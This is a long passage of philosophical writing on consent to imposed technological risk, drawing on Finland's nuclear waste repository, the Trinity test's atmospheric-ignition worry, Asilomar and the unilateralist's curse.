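Hypothetical consent seems a promising replacement for actual consent because nobody can hold out for more money in an imaginary negotiation. Suppose people had to choose rules for dangerous technologies without knowing whether they would be a plant's neighbours or its distant customers. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational person would consider herself equally likely to be anyone and choose the rules with the highest average well-being. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), argued that people in a similar situation would be more cautious and choose rules that make the worst-off position as good as possible.

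The two approaches lead to different answers about a technology that makes everyone somewhat richer and kills one person in 100,000. Harsanyi's chooser accepts it if the money is worth the small chance of death. Someone who applied Rawls's caution to single risks would refuse it, because the people it kills end up worst off. Rawls need not have accepted this result, since he meant his argument for the basic institutions of a society. Still, two careful theorists can start from nearly the same imaginary meeting and reach opposite conclusions, which supports Hansson's doubts about hypothetical consent.

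According to Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if someone who knows their own position could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person's complaint is considered separately, so a million small conveniences cannot outweigh one person's death simply by their number. With risks, it is difficult to decide whether to measure a person's complaint before or after the outcome is known.

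Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated with one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of death and otherwise leaves them unharmed. If avoiding the limp is worth that small chance of death, the second vaccine is better for every child judged ex ante, by each child's prospects. But about a thousand children will die, and judged ex post, by what actually happens, each of them has a far stronger complaint than a child with a limp. Frick defends the ex ante view.

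The ex post view leads back towards paralysis, because an aeroplane will sooner or later fall on somebody's house, and that person's life matters more to them than the hours saved matter to any passenger. The view also relies on complaints that people may be unable to make. Hansson imagines three chemicals, with 1,000 people exposed to each. The first gives five people a rare liver cancer that hardly anyone gets otherwise. The second raises leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, and the third raises lung cancer cases from 100 to 105. All three do the same amount of harm, but only the victims of the first can know who they are. The five extra lung cancers are within normal variation, so nobody can even show that the third chemical had any victims.

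The ex ante view has the opposite weakness, because it can permit terrible treatment if a lottery decides who receives it. Suppose a government picks one person in a million at random each year for a fatal medical experiment, and the results reduce everyone's yearly chance of death by ten in a million. Everyone's prospects improve. Frick tries to exclude such schemes by requiring that each step be justifiable to each person when somebody carries it out, and nobody can justify the experiment to the person the lottery has picked.

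The ex ante view of a risk also depends on how much people know. In an example that Steigleder borrows from Stephen Perry, a poison makes a quarter of adults seriously ill, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones, so each person faces a one-in-four chance. If a laboratory then develops a test for the trait that makes people vulnerable, the poison will affect the same people as before, but ex ante some are now certain to fall ill and others are certain not to. Similarly, a plant may look like a good prospect to a citizen who does not know where it will be, and a very bad one to a family that fishes beside it. A developer who describes people's prospects "on average" has often left out the facts on which their objections would depend.

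### Rights with exceptions, and fair systems of risk

Steigleder avoids the lottery problem by starting from rights, and he tries to avoid paralysis by giving rights to both sides. Everyone has a right not to be put at risk of serious harm by others without sufficient reason, but also a right, within limits, to act in ways that put others at risk. The first right has priority because the person who acts can decide whether to do so, while the person exposed to the risk has no such choice.

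He calls a risk an F-risk, for "freedom", if a general ban on it would restrict people too much. Examples are going out with a cold and reading a borrowed book over coffee, if the reader can replace the book. He also counts careful driving, because an attentive driver can be confident that her car will not kill anyone. He calls all other risks W-risks, for "well-being", and he thinks people may impose them only if those affected have given informed and voluntary agreement, if a more important right is at stake in an emergency, or if the risk belongs to a practice that protects everyone from greater dangers.

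Most large technologies could be justified only by the last reason. Steigleder thinks it applies to many of the technologies that heat homes and keep food supplies reliable, since people would face worse dangers without them. The community must then insure everyone against the harm, and those who gain most must contribute most. Risks need not be equal, but each person's rights must be better protected than they would be otherwise. A practice does not qualify if it endangers one group merely to improve another group's opportunities.

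Steigleder's treatment of driving seems too generous. One careful driver can be confident that she will not kill anyone, but a government deciding whether to allow cars can predict that some of its millions of drivers will, and only the third reason could justify those deaths. He does consider drivers collectively when he discusses exhaust fumes, which hurt people only because many drivers produce them together.

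In 2003, Hansson proposed a simpler rule. Everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the person's own advantage. A neighbour's furnace puts a resident at risk, her car puts the neighbour at risk, and both live better in a society that allows furnaces and cars. The rule doesn't require each risk to benefit her separately. The imaginary factory fails the test unless its neighbours get enough from other parts of the system to make up for what they suffer.

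A system in which people impose risks on one another and share the benefits comes closer than the other replacements for consent to what people value in a trade, because those who bear a danger also receive a benefit. But it does not require anyone to ask them. A resident who would rather have neither furnaces nor cars must accept someone else's judgement that the system is good for her. Steigleder adds that it is hard to check whether the risks people impose on one another balance. The result depends on which risks one counts as part of the system, and a developer will want to include enough of them to make the risks appear balanced.

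Applying either rule also requires some idea of what the technology does. Steigleder defines a risk as a realistic possibility of harm, judged by what a reasonable person would have to assume at the time. An effect nobody has thought of is not a risk under this definition, and nobody can say whether a system that includes such effects works to anyone's advantage. For a very new technology, Hansson's rule can therefore support only a provisional judgement, which people must be able to revise when they learn more.

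### Ten deaths or a million

The replacements have another gap when the same accident would kill everyone. Suppose each of a million people faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of death in a given year. Those risks could be independent, as with a rare allergy to a new food, or they could all come from a single accident at a new plant that would kill the whole million.

| | Independent risks | One common risk |
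|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected number of deaths | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody dies | about 1 in 22,000 | 99,999 in 100,000 |
| Chance that everyone dies | practically none | 1 in 100,000 |

With independent risks, the number of deaths will be between 4 and 16 in about 96 years out of 100, and the community will survive these losses. With the common risk, almost every year passes without a death, but everyone in the community could die in a single year.

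Standard risk analysis multiplies the number of deaths by their probability, so it treats the two versions as equal. So does the ex ante view, because each person's prospects are the same in both. The ex post view may even favour the common risk if it considers how likely complaints are, since the allergy will almost certainly leave somebody with a grave complaint and the plant almost certainly won't.

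One reason for that preference is that the common risk singles nobody out. Another is that a parent might rather share her children's fate than outlive them. *Risk Ethics* observes that people usually give very large disasters more weight than multiplying probability by harm would give them, and that some writers regard this calculation as a useful protection against expensive overcaution.

A risk that could kill a whole community of a million people at once threatens more than their individual lives. If a food kills ten of them, the others can look after the children of the dead, compensate the families and ban the food. If everyone dies, the community's language or customs, its unfinished work and all its future members are lost too. Nobody is left to help, so the community cannot meet Steigleder's requirement that it insure its members. He recommends special precaution against catastrophic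 risks, even if that means doing too much, unless the precautions could themselves cause a catastrophe.

A risk that falls on many people at once is also harder to learn about. Ten deaths from an allergy in the first year would alert doctors. If a plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster each year runs for a century without an accident, people will naturally think it safe, but a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance would also run for a century without one about 90 per cent of the time. This matters for any technology that might kill everyone at once, as some researchers fear advanced AI could.

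It can be hard to tell which kind of risk one faces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes a factory hall with three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But one fire could destroy all three, or a mechanic could make the same mistake on each. An engineer who assumes independence may therefore describe a common risk as negligible.

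Even unanimous consent would not fully address a risk to a whole community. A million residents could each accept the danger to their own lives, but the community's survival also matters to people not yet born into it.

### A bargain with people who are not there

In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, director of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote that nuclear engineers had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered an inexhaustible source of energy from breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. In return, society would have to maintain careful, long-lived institutions of a kind it was not used to. Weinberg thought the energy was worth this commitment.

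Faust, however, pledged only his own soul, but much of the burden of nuclear power falls on people who did not agree to it. Van de Poel notes that the waste must be stored safely for up to 10,000 years, while people have little more than fifty years' experience with nuclear energy. Weinberg's defenders could answer that each generation guarding the waste would also get electricity, since breeder reactors were supposed to run for as long as anyone needed them. But if a country uses reactors for a century and then turns to something else, most of the people living with the waste will get no electricity from them.

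Later people also inherit benefits, including the roads, medicines and wealth that cheap electricity helped to produce. One could try to extend Hansson's fair system to future generations by counting these benefits. But people today can endanger those who live in 2500, who can't do anything to them in return, or even bargain or threaten. Today's decision-makers therefore have to judge whether the system is fair without hearing any complaint from those future people.

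In *Burying Uncertainty* (1993), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette opposed sealing nuclear waste permanently underground. She argued that geologists could not reliably predict how a site would behave over thousands of years, and that the people who would bear the consequences could not consent. She preferred storing the waste for about a century where people could monitor and retrieve it while knowledge improved.

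The company that applied to build Finland's repository drew the opposite conclusion from a similar concern. The Finnish Government's *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2000) records the company's argument that burial would free future generations from managing the waste. The application also cited a principle that the predicted health effects on future generations must be no greater than those people now consider acceptable. That is a sensible minimum, but people who accept such effects now also use the electricity, whereas future generations would bear them without it.

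Both sides appeal to what later people would want. Storage above ground lets them change the arrangement, but they must keep paying for guards, and a war or an economic collapse could leave the waste unguarded. Burial requires little work from them, but it makes mistakes harder to correct. The company said the fuel could still be brought back to the surface. If that remains true in practice, burial keeps some of the advantage Shrader-Frechette wanted, though only for people who know the waste is there and have the means to reach it.

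### People who would not otherwise exist

A deeper problem is that today's choices also affect who will be born. In an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a community chooses an energy policy that raises its standard of living for a century. It buries the nuclear waste where no earthquake will occur for several hundred years. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people.

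The non-identity problem makes it hard to explain how the community wronged the earthquake's victims, though it seems obvious that it did. Under a safer policy, people would have taken different jobs, met different partners and had children at different times, and a couple who conceive a month later have a different child. Parfit supposes that after a few centuries, nobody alive would have existed under the safer policy. If the victims had lives worth living before the earthquake, the policy did not make them worse off, because without it they would never have lived. Since consent permits what would otherwise wrong someone, there seems to be nothing here for anyone to consent to.

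Some victims of the risky policy might be glad to exist and still refuse to excuse the people who left the waste. A defender of the policy might argue that if the victims understood that they owe their existence to it, they would be glad the community had chosen it and would waive any complaint. But that approval is imagined, and it would come only after the fact.

James Woodward argued in 1986 that an act can violate someone's rights even if it leaves him better off. Suppose an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes. The refusal saved his life, but the airline still wronged him. By the same reasoning, people living above a leaking repository could have a right to safe ground, even though they owe their existence to the policy that made it unsafe. The comparison is imperfect because the airline could have respected the man's rights by selling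 him the ticket. The community could not have given these particular people safe ground, because they would not have existed under the safer policy.

Seana Shiffrin's 1999 reply is more directly about consent. She imagines a rich man who wants to share his wealth with islanders he cannot contact, so he drops gold cubes on them from an aeroplane. One cube breaks an islander's arm. The gold benefits the islander far more than the injury harms him, and he may be glad on balance that it fell. But the rich man still seems to owe him an apology and perhaps compensation, because he injured him without permission in order to give him a benefit he did not need. Shiffrin thinks parents do something similar whenever they have a child. If so, giving people existence does not excuse the harms that come with it. But her argument also makes ordinary parenthood morally questionable, and many people will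 take that as a reason to doubt it.

Parfit himself looked for a reply that doesn't depend on anyone being harmed. If the same number of people will live whichever policy the community chooses, it is worse if those who live have worse lives than the people who would have lived instead. This explains what is wrong with the risky policy more simply than the other replies. It gives less guidance when the policies lead to populations of different sizes, and Parfit never found a general principle that satisfied him. This reply also makes consent irrelevant, because the objection to the policy no longer depends on whether anyone gave permission.

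Nobody today can get permission from people who will live in a thousand years. It is also doubtful that anyone could accept a danger on their behalf as a guardian does for a child, since a guardian can watch how the child fares and change course. The non-identity problem matters much less for the next few decades, because many of the people whom a technology will harm in thirty years are already alive and can ask why nobody consulted their parents.

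### How Finland found a place for its waste

Living people can at least consent to a repository near them, and Finland has gone further than any other country in seeking that consent. Under its Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, the government can approve a nuclear facility only if the host municipality is in favour. On 24 January 2000 the council of Eurajoki, on the west coast, voted 20 to 7 to accept a repository for spent fuel at Olkiluoto, which already had a nuclear power station. Parliament approved the plan in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3 (Nuclear Engineering International, 2001).

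Eurajoki had not always been willing to host a repository. Kojo (2008), in *Compensation as Means for Local Acceptance*, describes how its councillors voted in 1993 to keep a sentence in a municipal document that ruled one out, then voted in December 1994 to remove it. Between the votes, Parliament banned the export and import of nuclear waste, so Finland's waste would have to stay in the country and Finland could not take waste from other countries. Money also mattered, because the power company TVO had provided a third of the municipality's tax revenue during the 1980s and a tax reform in the early 1990s had upset the municipality's finances.

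From January 1998, a working party of local politicians and company representatives negotiated over compensation. Posiva, the waste company that TVO part-owns, agreed to lease an old mansion from the municipality and to lend the municipality €6.9 million for a new home for the elderly. The rent would repay the loan. Researchers could not read the minutes of these meetings until after a court decision in 2006.

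This agreement meets the conditions for a trade rather well. The municipality offered something of its own, received something in return and could legally refuse. Posiva sent a report on the project to every household in Eurajoki and the neighbouring municipalities, and the ministry held a public hearing, whereas no one at Minamata had anything comparable.

However, Eurajoki's right to refuse the repository was weaker in practice than in law. Most of Finland's spent fuel was already in pools at Olkiluoto, so a vote against the repository would not have removed the waste. Councillors also heard that the company could build a few hundred metres away, across the municipal boundary, where the neighbouring municipality would collect the property tax. Eurajoki might then have faced much the same danger without that revenue. The neighbouring municipalities could give their opinions but had no veto,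 although radiation could also reach them.

The council also depended on others for its information. Kojo reports that Finnish municipalities could not help direct the technical research on safety or order state-funded studies of their own. In Sweden, by contrast, a national waste fund paid municipalities for their own information work. *Community divided* (Kari, Kojo and Litmanen 2010) discusses the view that places like Eurajoki are "nuclear oases", small and remote communities that accept waste because they rely on a powerful industry. Jalonen (2014) gives a friendlier explanation, that residents were used to the power station, had benefited from it and trusted the people who ran it. Both explanations can be true, because people can know an industry well, have good reason to trust it and still be too dependent on it to risk offending it. In a 2008 survey of Eurajoki, women and poorer residents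 were more inclined to oppose the repository.

Offering people money to accept a risk can make them less willing to accept it. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Swiss communities near possible sites whether they would accept a repository for less dangerous nuclear waste. About half said yes. When the researchers added an offer of yearly compensation to the question, support fell to about a quarter. One explanation is that some residents would have accepted the waste as a public duty but refused when the offer of money made it seem that they were selling their safety.

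Other countries have given communities weaker rights or overruled their objections. Swedish municipalities also have a veto, though it was uncertain whether it would hold if the national government opposed it. The veto was never tested, because the host municipality agreed in 2020, and construction began in 2025, according to insider.gr's *Φινλανδία*, a Greek news report. In the United States, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987. Nevada used its legal right to object in 2002 and Congress overruled it, but the state kept resisting and the repository never opened.

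On 22 October 2026 the Finnish government gave Posiva an operating licence, which Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026) describes as the first in the world for the final disposal of spent fuel. Earlier in the review, World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* reported that the regulator, STUK, expected further answers from Posiva in early 2026 and still had to analyse how some uncertainties in the safety case affected long-term safety. STUK concluded in August 2026 that the facility met the legal requirements. The councillors had voted in 2000, more than a quarter of a century before the safety review was complete. They knew the project would need further licences, so they were agreeing to continued investigation as much as to the burial of waste.

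Disposal has not begun at Finland's repository for used nuclear fuel. *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, must inspect the facility first and that Posiva has given no starting date. The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. A bad weld in one canister might release a little radioactivity, but a mistake in the common design could affect them all. Posiva must submit an updated long-term safety case within ten years. It must also preserve its essential records for the state, which will take over responsibility for the fuel after the repository closes. Filling the repository should take until the 2120s, so the people who will decide whether to seal it have not been born yet.

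## Who makes the decision when a small group builds the technology

The councillors of Eurajoki voted on a repository that other people had designed. Posiva built it, and its engineers and the regulator's staff understood it best, but the municipality and Parliament had the legal power to refuse it. With many technologies, nobody outside the group that builds them has had that power.

The question of who decided can mean who caused the outcome, who understood the choice, or who was entitled to make it. A surgeon makes the cut and understands it better than the patient does, but the patient is entitled to decide whether it happens, and disclosure gives the patient some of the surgeon's understanding. When only the small group building a technology understands it, people easily make the mistake of thinking that the group is also entitled to decide.

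### The first atomic bomb and the fear of burning air

On 16 July 1945, the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, exploded the first one in the New Mexico desert in a test they called Trinity. Three years earlier, some of them had wondered whether such an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere.

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the worry that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released might spread the reaction across the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, discussed this with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton recalled that the two men thought they would need further experiments to be sure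 it could not happen. Hans Bethe, the project's leading theorist, calculated that it was extremely unlikely, but nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse until after the bomb was tested.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report in 1946. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them. The three had no measurements, so they assumed that nitrogen fused about as readily as the size of its nuclei would allow, which probably exaggerated the danger. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

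The historian Alex Wellerstein notes, in a comment printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), that at the most dangerous temperature the energy losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. That temperature was tens of billions of degrees, whereas a bomb of the time heated the surrounding air to around a million. The report also left open a remote possibility that air might burn in some less simple way than the one it analysed. It called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and good experiments were lacking.

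Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, says the test went ahead despite that last sentence, but the three men wrote it a year after the test. In July 1945 the physicists had Bethe's calculation and some work by Konopinski, which Bethe remembered as settling the matter, but they had no measurements. Measurements made with an accelerator at Oak Ridge in the early 1950s showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who made them, said nobody had told him directly why they mattered.

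If the physicists had disclosed the risk in 1945 as a doctor would to a patient, they would have said that the air almost certainly could not burn, that this conclusion depended on a rate nobody had measured, and that the project could measure it first if it accepted a delay, perhaps of years. If the danger was real, it threatened everyone alive, and telling them all would have revealed the bomb to the enemy. The physicists could instead have told the President and a few leaders of Congress. Compton, Bethe and Teller all remembered physicists settling the question among themselves.

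The public heard about the risk after the test. Time magazine reported that Bethe had assured the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) told general readers that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins", but that any improved bomb would need detailed study before a test. This disclosure was good but came eight months late. If the President had heard about the risk in time, he would very likely have approved the test anyway, but someone with a claim to make that decision would have made it.

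The report also missed a reaction that did affect everybody. Neutrons from a bomb turn some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon. Wiescher and Langanke describe how nuclear tests doubled the atmosphere's level of this carbon in the 1960s, and some of it is still in people's bodies.

### Compton's three in a million

In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl S. Buck wrote that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth were more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage.

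The story is not very reliable. Buck published it fourteen years after the test, and Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that Compton had never seen his calculations or Konopinski's better ones. When Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was impossible. The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of the original figure.

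The calculation also could not have produced such a probability by itself. It compared energy gained with energy lost and gave a ratio of 1.6. To turn that ratio into a probability, somebody would have had to judge how likely the assumptions were to be wrong, and Buck does not explain in the passage who did that.

Bethe's later certainty also deserves some skepticism. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject by the time he spoke to Horgan and played down how much concern there had been in 1945. Teller recalled in a Web of Stories interview that Compton took the danger seriously enough to make it one of his main arguments for setting up a separate laboratory.

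If Compton did set the limit Buck reported, he accepted a chance of up to three in a million that everyone would die. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that limit comes to an expected 7,000 deaths. A physicist may be the best person to say whether the chance is above or below the limit, but physics cannot show that the limit should be three in a million instead of three in a billion, because that depends on how much the bomb was worth, and to whom. Compton reportedly told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending mankind. Many people might have agreed with him, but he was making that judgment for everyone.

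### Why knowing more is not enough

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people have a right to rule because they know better. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) pairs this with the political scientist Robert Dahl's objection to rule by "guardians", which is that no identifiable group has ever shown the knowledge and virtue the role would need. Dahl's objection would weaken if a group did turn out to be wise and good, but Estlund's would still apply, just as a patient may refuse even the best surgeon.

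Joseph Raz's account of authority is more favorable to experts. He holds that an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directions than by deciding for themselves. People don't need to understand an expert's reasoning, but they do need to be able to judge the expert's past record. Bethe had an excellent record in nuclear physics, but neither he nor anyone else had a record of deciding whether to risk igniting the atmosphere.

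The physicists could reply that they were not acting on their own authority, since an elected government had hired them to build the bomb. This is a strong reply up to a point, because a wartime government can authorise a secret weapon on behalf of its citizens. But in approving the bomb, the government did not accept the risk of igniting the atmosphere unless someone had told it about that risk. It also had no authority to accept the risk for people in other countries, such as Sweden or Brazil.

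Democracies let experts make some decisions, as when a central bank sets interest rates. Rost points out that this works because the legislature can watch the experts and take the power back. Congress could hardly supervise a project that most of its members had never heard of, and nobody can reverse a decision that has destroyed the atmosphere.

### The biologists who stopped

Biologists handled a similar problem more openly in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a microbe carrying new genes might escape and cause disease. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend this work until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines for starting again (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist’s Curse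 and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*).

Unlike the physicists, the biologists were not at war, could talk in public, and could wait a few months without losing much. Even with these advantages, they deserve credit for stopping before anyone had been hurt. But the people who would cause the risk, and who understood it best, again decided how much of it was acceptable. Many of them were keen to get back to work, and the people who cleaned the laboratories or lived near them had no vote.

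In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suspended the riskier recombinant DNA experiments in the city while a panel of residents reviewed them. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead with some added precautions. This was close to what the scientists had wanted, which suggests that the existing safety guidelines were sensible and that asking residents was not as impractical as experts often assume.

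Asilomar worked because nearly everyone who could do the experiments knew about the agreement and kept to it. A single laboratory that thought the fears were exaggerated could have ended the pause.

### When any one group can go ahead

Bostrom and colleagues use the term "unilateralist's curse" for the problem that arises when each of several groups can launch a project that affects everyone, whatever the others think. In 1859, many people could have released European rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought a few would do little harm and provide some hunting, so he imported a dozen or two. His rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, regardless of how many other landowners had decided against the idea.

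Suppose a project is in fact harmful, and each of N groups has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. If the groups judge independently, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each group is right 95 times out of 100, a single group wrongly proceeds 5 per cent of the time. With ten groups, the chance that at least one wrongly proceeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With twenty groups, it is 64 per cent.

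This can happen even if none of the groups is greedy or reckless. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, every group wants the common good, and each group's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The average estimate may be very accurate, but the most optimistic group is the one that acts, and its estimate is usually too high. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that auctions have the same problem, because the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

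Real groups rarely judge independently. They read the same papers, hire from the same universities and may rely on the same untested assumption. Before 1945, for example, everyone who considered whether the air could burn relied on a guess about nitrogen. The next table compares groups that judge independently with groups that always share one judgement. In the middle column, the groups share a judgement half the time and judge independently the other half. In every column, each group is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

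| Ten groups and a harmful project | Independent judgements | Shared half the time | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one group proceeds | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| Chance that a majority votes to proceed | about 1 in 360,000 | 2.5% | 5% |

Correlation between the groups' judgments weakens the curse, because ten groups that think alike amount to one group. It also removes most of the protection that a vote would give, which depends on six groups almost never making the same mistake independently. Groups that think alike make their mistakes unanimously, and an outsider may take the agreement of ten expert groups as strong evidence that the project is safe. If commercial rivalry pushes all ten towards optimism, p itself rises, and neither decision rule in the table corrects for that.

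The curse works in reverse when any one party can block a project. If ten groups can each veto a beneficial project, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will block it. The town of 10,000 where every resident had a veto over the plant is an extreme case.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each group becomes less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. Groups can share their evidence before deciding. If they cannot communicate, each can assume it is the most optimistic and require a higher estimate of the project's value before acting. In one version of the model, the true values of projects and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one group is able to act, it should proceed whenever its estimate is above zero. If two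 groups are able to act, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and if there are four, each should wait for at least 1. The simplest remedy is for everyone who could act to vote and abide by the result, even those who still think the majority is wrong.

A vote among the people building a technology excludes those who could have built it but decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues observe that this makes approval more likely. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, helped start Britain's bomb project and then joined the American one. He left before the first bomb was tested, so a vote among the scientists still at Los Alamos in July 1945 would not have included him.

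### Who should have a say

Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three groups able to launch a project approve of it, but nearly all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. Going ahead seems wrong even though most of the groups are in favour. The *all-affected principle* explains why, since it holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in making it.

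The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is attractive, but it is hard to work out who those people are. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that nobody can know whom a decision affects until it has been made, and often not until much later, so the principle has to include everyone the decision might affect. For many decisions, that means everyone in the world. In the case of the Trinity test, every human being had a stake if the explosion could set the air on fire; otherwise, the people most directly affected were those within reach of the explosion and its fallout. The physicists would have had to find out whether the air could burn before they could identify the voters, but the voters were supposed to decide what to do while that was still unknown.

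No one can list the people a technology will affect in ways that nobody has thought of. Some of those people may not have been born yet.

Being affected by a decision does not always entitle a person to a vote on it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gave the example of a woman whom four men want to marry. Her choice matters enormously to all four suitors, but it is hers to make and should not be settled by a majority vote among the five of them. An inventor could say the same about what she does in her own workshop. The comparison fails once the invention can injure people outside the workshop, because the rejected suitors lose only something they had no right to. The woollen croppers, whose customers were free to buy cheaper cloth, were more like the suitors than a family downstream of a chemical plant is.

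The narrower *all-subjected principle* gives a say to everyone who must obey the decision, usually because they live under the law that enforces it. This group is much easier to identify, because states know roughly whom their laws bind. The principle also fits the common view that those who hold power over people must answer to them. By this standard, only Americans should have had a say over the Trinity test, through their government, and the municipalities next to Eurajoki could not complain that they had no veto.

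This principle seems too narrow for technologies that cross borders. A gene drive released in one country could spread through a wild population into a neighboring country, where people would have to live with it even though nobody had ordered them to do anything. A private company doesn't command anyone, so the principle does not apply to its decisions until a state either regulates the company or chooses not to. Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that even the narrow principle can reach further than it first appears, because a state's border controls also coerce foreigners who want to enter.

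A compromise would give a say to people who face serious harm they cannot avoid, but not to those who would merely be annoyed or outcompeted. Somebody still has to decide what counts as serious, and developers and bystanders will disagree about it. The people who decide cannot be elected by everyone entitled to vote, because their decision determines who is entitled to vote. Some cases are clear despite these problems, since any reasonable standard would give a say to people living near a plant that may poison them.

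### Inventors who did not ask

Most inventors have never asked for permission, and many people think this is right. Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) argues that people should be free to try out new technologies by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that those technologies will do serious harm. People who must first prove that a new technology is safe may never build it, because often the only way to learn what it does is to use it.

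A public vote could also have stopped some very good ideas. During a smallpox epidemic in Boston in 1721, the physician Zabdiel Boylston deliberately gave people a mild case of the disease by putting infected matter into small cuts. Most of the town's doctors opposed him, its officials told him to stop, and somebody threw a bomb into the house of Cotton Mather, the minister who had encouraged him. About 2 per cent of Boylston's patients died, compared with about 14 per cent of people who caught smallpox naturally, so more people would have died if he had waited for majority support.

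Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection to their own principle of conformity. They concede that it is not clear the principle would have done more good than harm in the past, because mavericks brought about much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and treats this concession as a reason to doubt that society should discourage people from acting alone.

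The historical record supports acting alone less than it seems to. People remember Boylston but forget the many inventors whose unpopular ideas were bad. Bostrom and colleagues add that scholars in the past were often far too deferential to authority, so a tendency to act alone may have corrected for that. Science now rewards people for being first, so the correction may no longer be needed. The record also could not include an invention that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. A long run of survivable mistakes is therefore little evidence of how often inventions are that dangerous.

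People have rarely voted on whether to adopt an invention, so nobody knows whether most would have been rejected. Patients and surgeons welcomed ether as an anaesthetic within months of its first public demonstration in 1846.

Delay is a more serious matter. Suppose a new treatment would save 50,000 lives a year, and reviewing it takes two years. If the treatment is sound, about 100,000 people die because of the review. Now suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the treatment would kill 5 million people and that the review would discover this. The review then saves 50,000 lives on average, fewer than are lost to the delay. If the possible disaster would kill 50 million, the review saves 500,000 lives on average, far more than are lost to the delay. The people who die waiting did not consent to the delay, just as the victims of a disaster would not have consented to the treatment, but they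 are harder to notice because nobody did anything to them.

Those who would require permission often reply that killing people is worse than failing to save them. That may justify some delay, but it hardly justifies unlimited delay.

The case for acting without permission is strongest when the people at risk are mostly volunteers and the inventor can stop if things go wrong. Boylston's patients had chosen the risk, and he could treat them one at a time. But they could infect others while they were ill, which is one reason his neighbours were angry. The case gets weaker as a technology puts more unwilling people at risk and becomes harder to withdraw.

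### "Someone else would build it anyway"

Developers who admit they are imposing a risk on others often say that refusing would be pointless because someone else would build the same thing. AI companies say this now, and the physicists of the 1940s had good reason to say it. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that scientists and engineers in many countries knew in advance how much the technology might matter and tried to build it.

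The claim that somebody else will build the technology anyway can be correct and important as a claim about consequences. If a rival will certainly build the same machine on the same day with the same care, one group's refusal changes nothing. But this is rarely certain. Suppose the machine will cause a million deaths, and there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody else will build it if the first group does not. Refusing still prevents 100,000 deaths on average, and may also give people time to learn how to prevent the rest.

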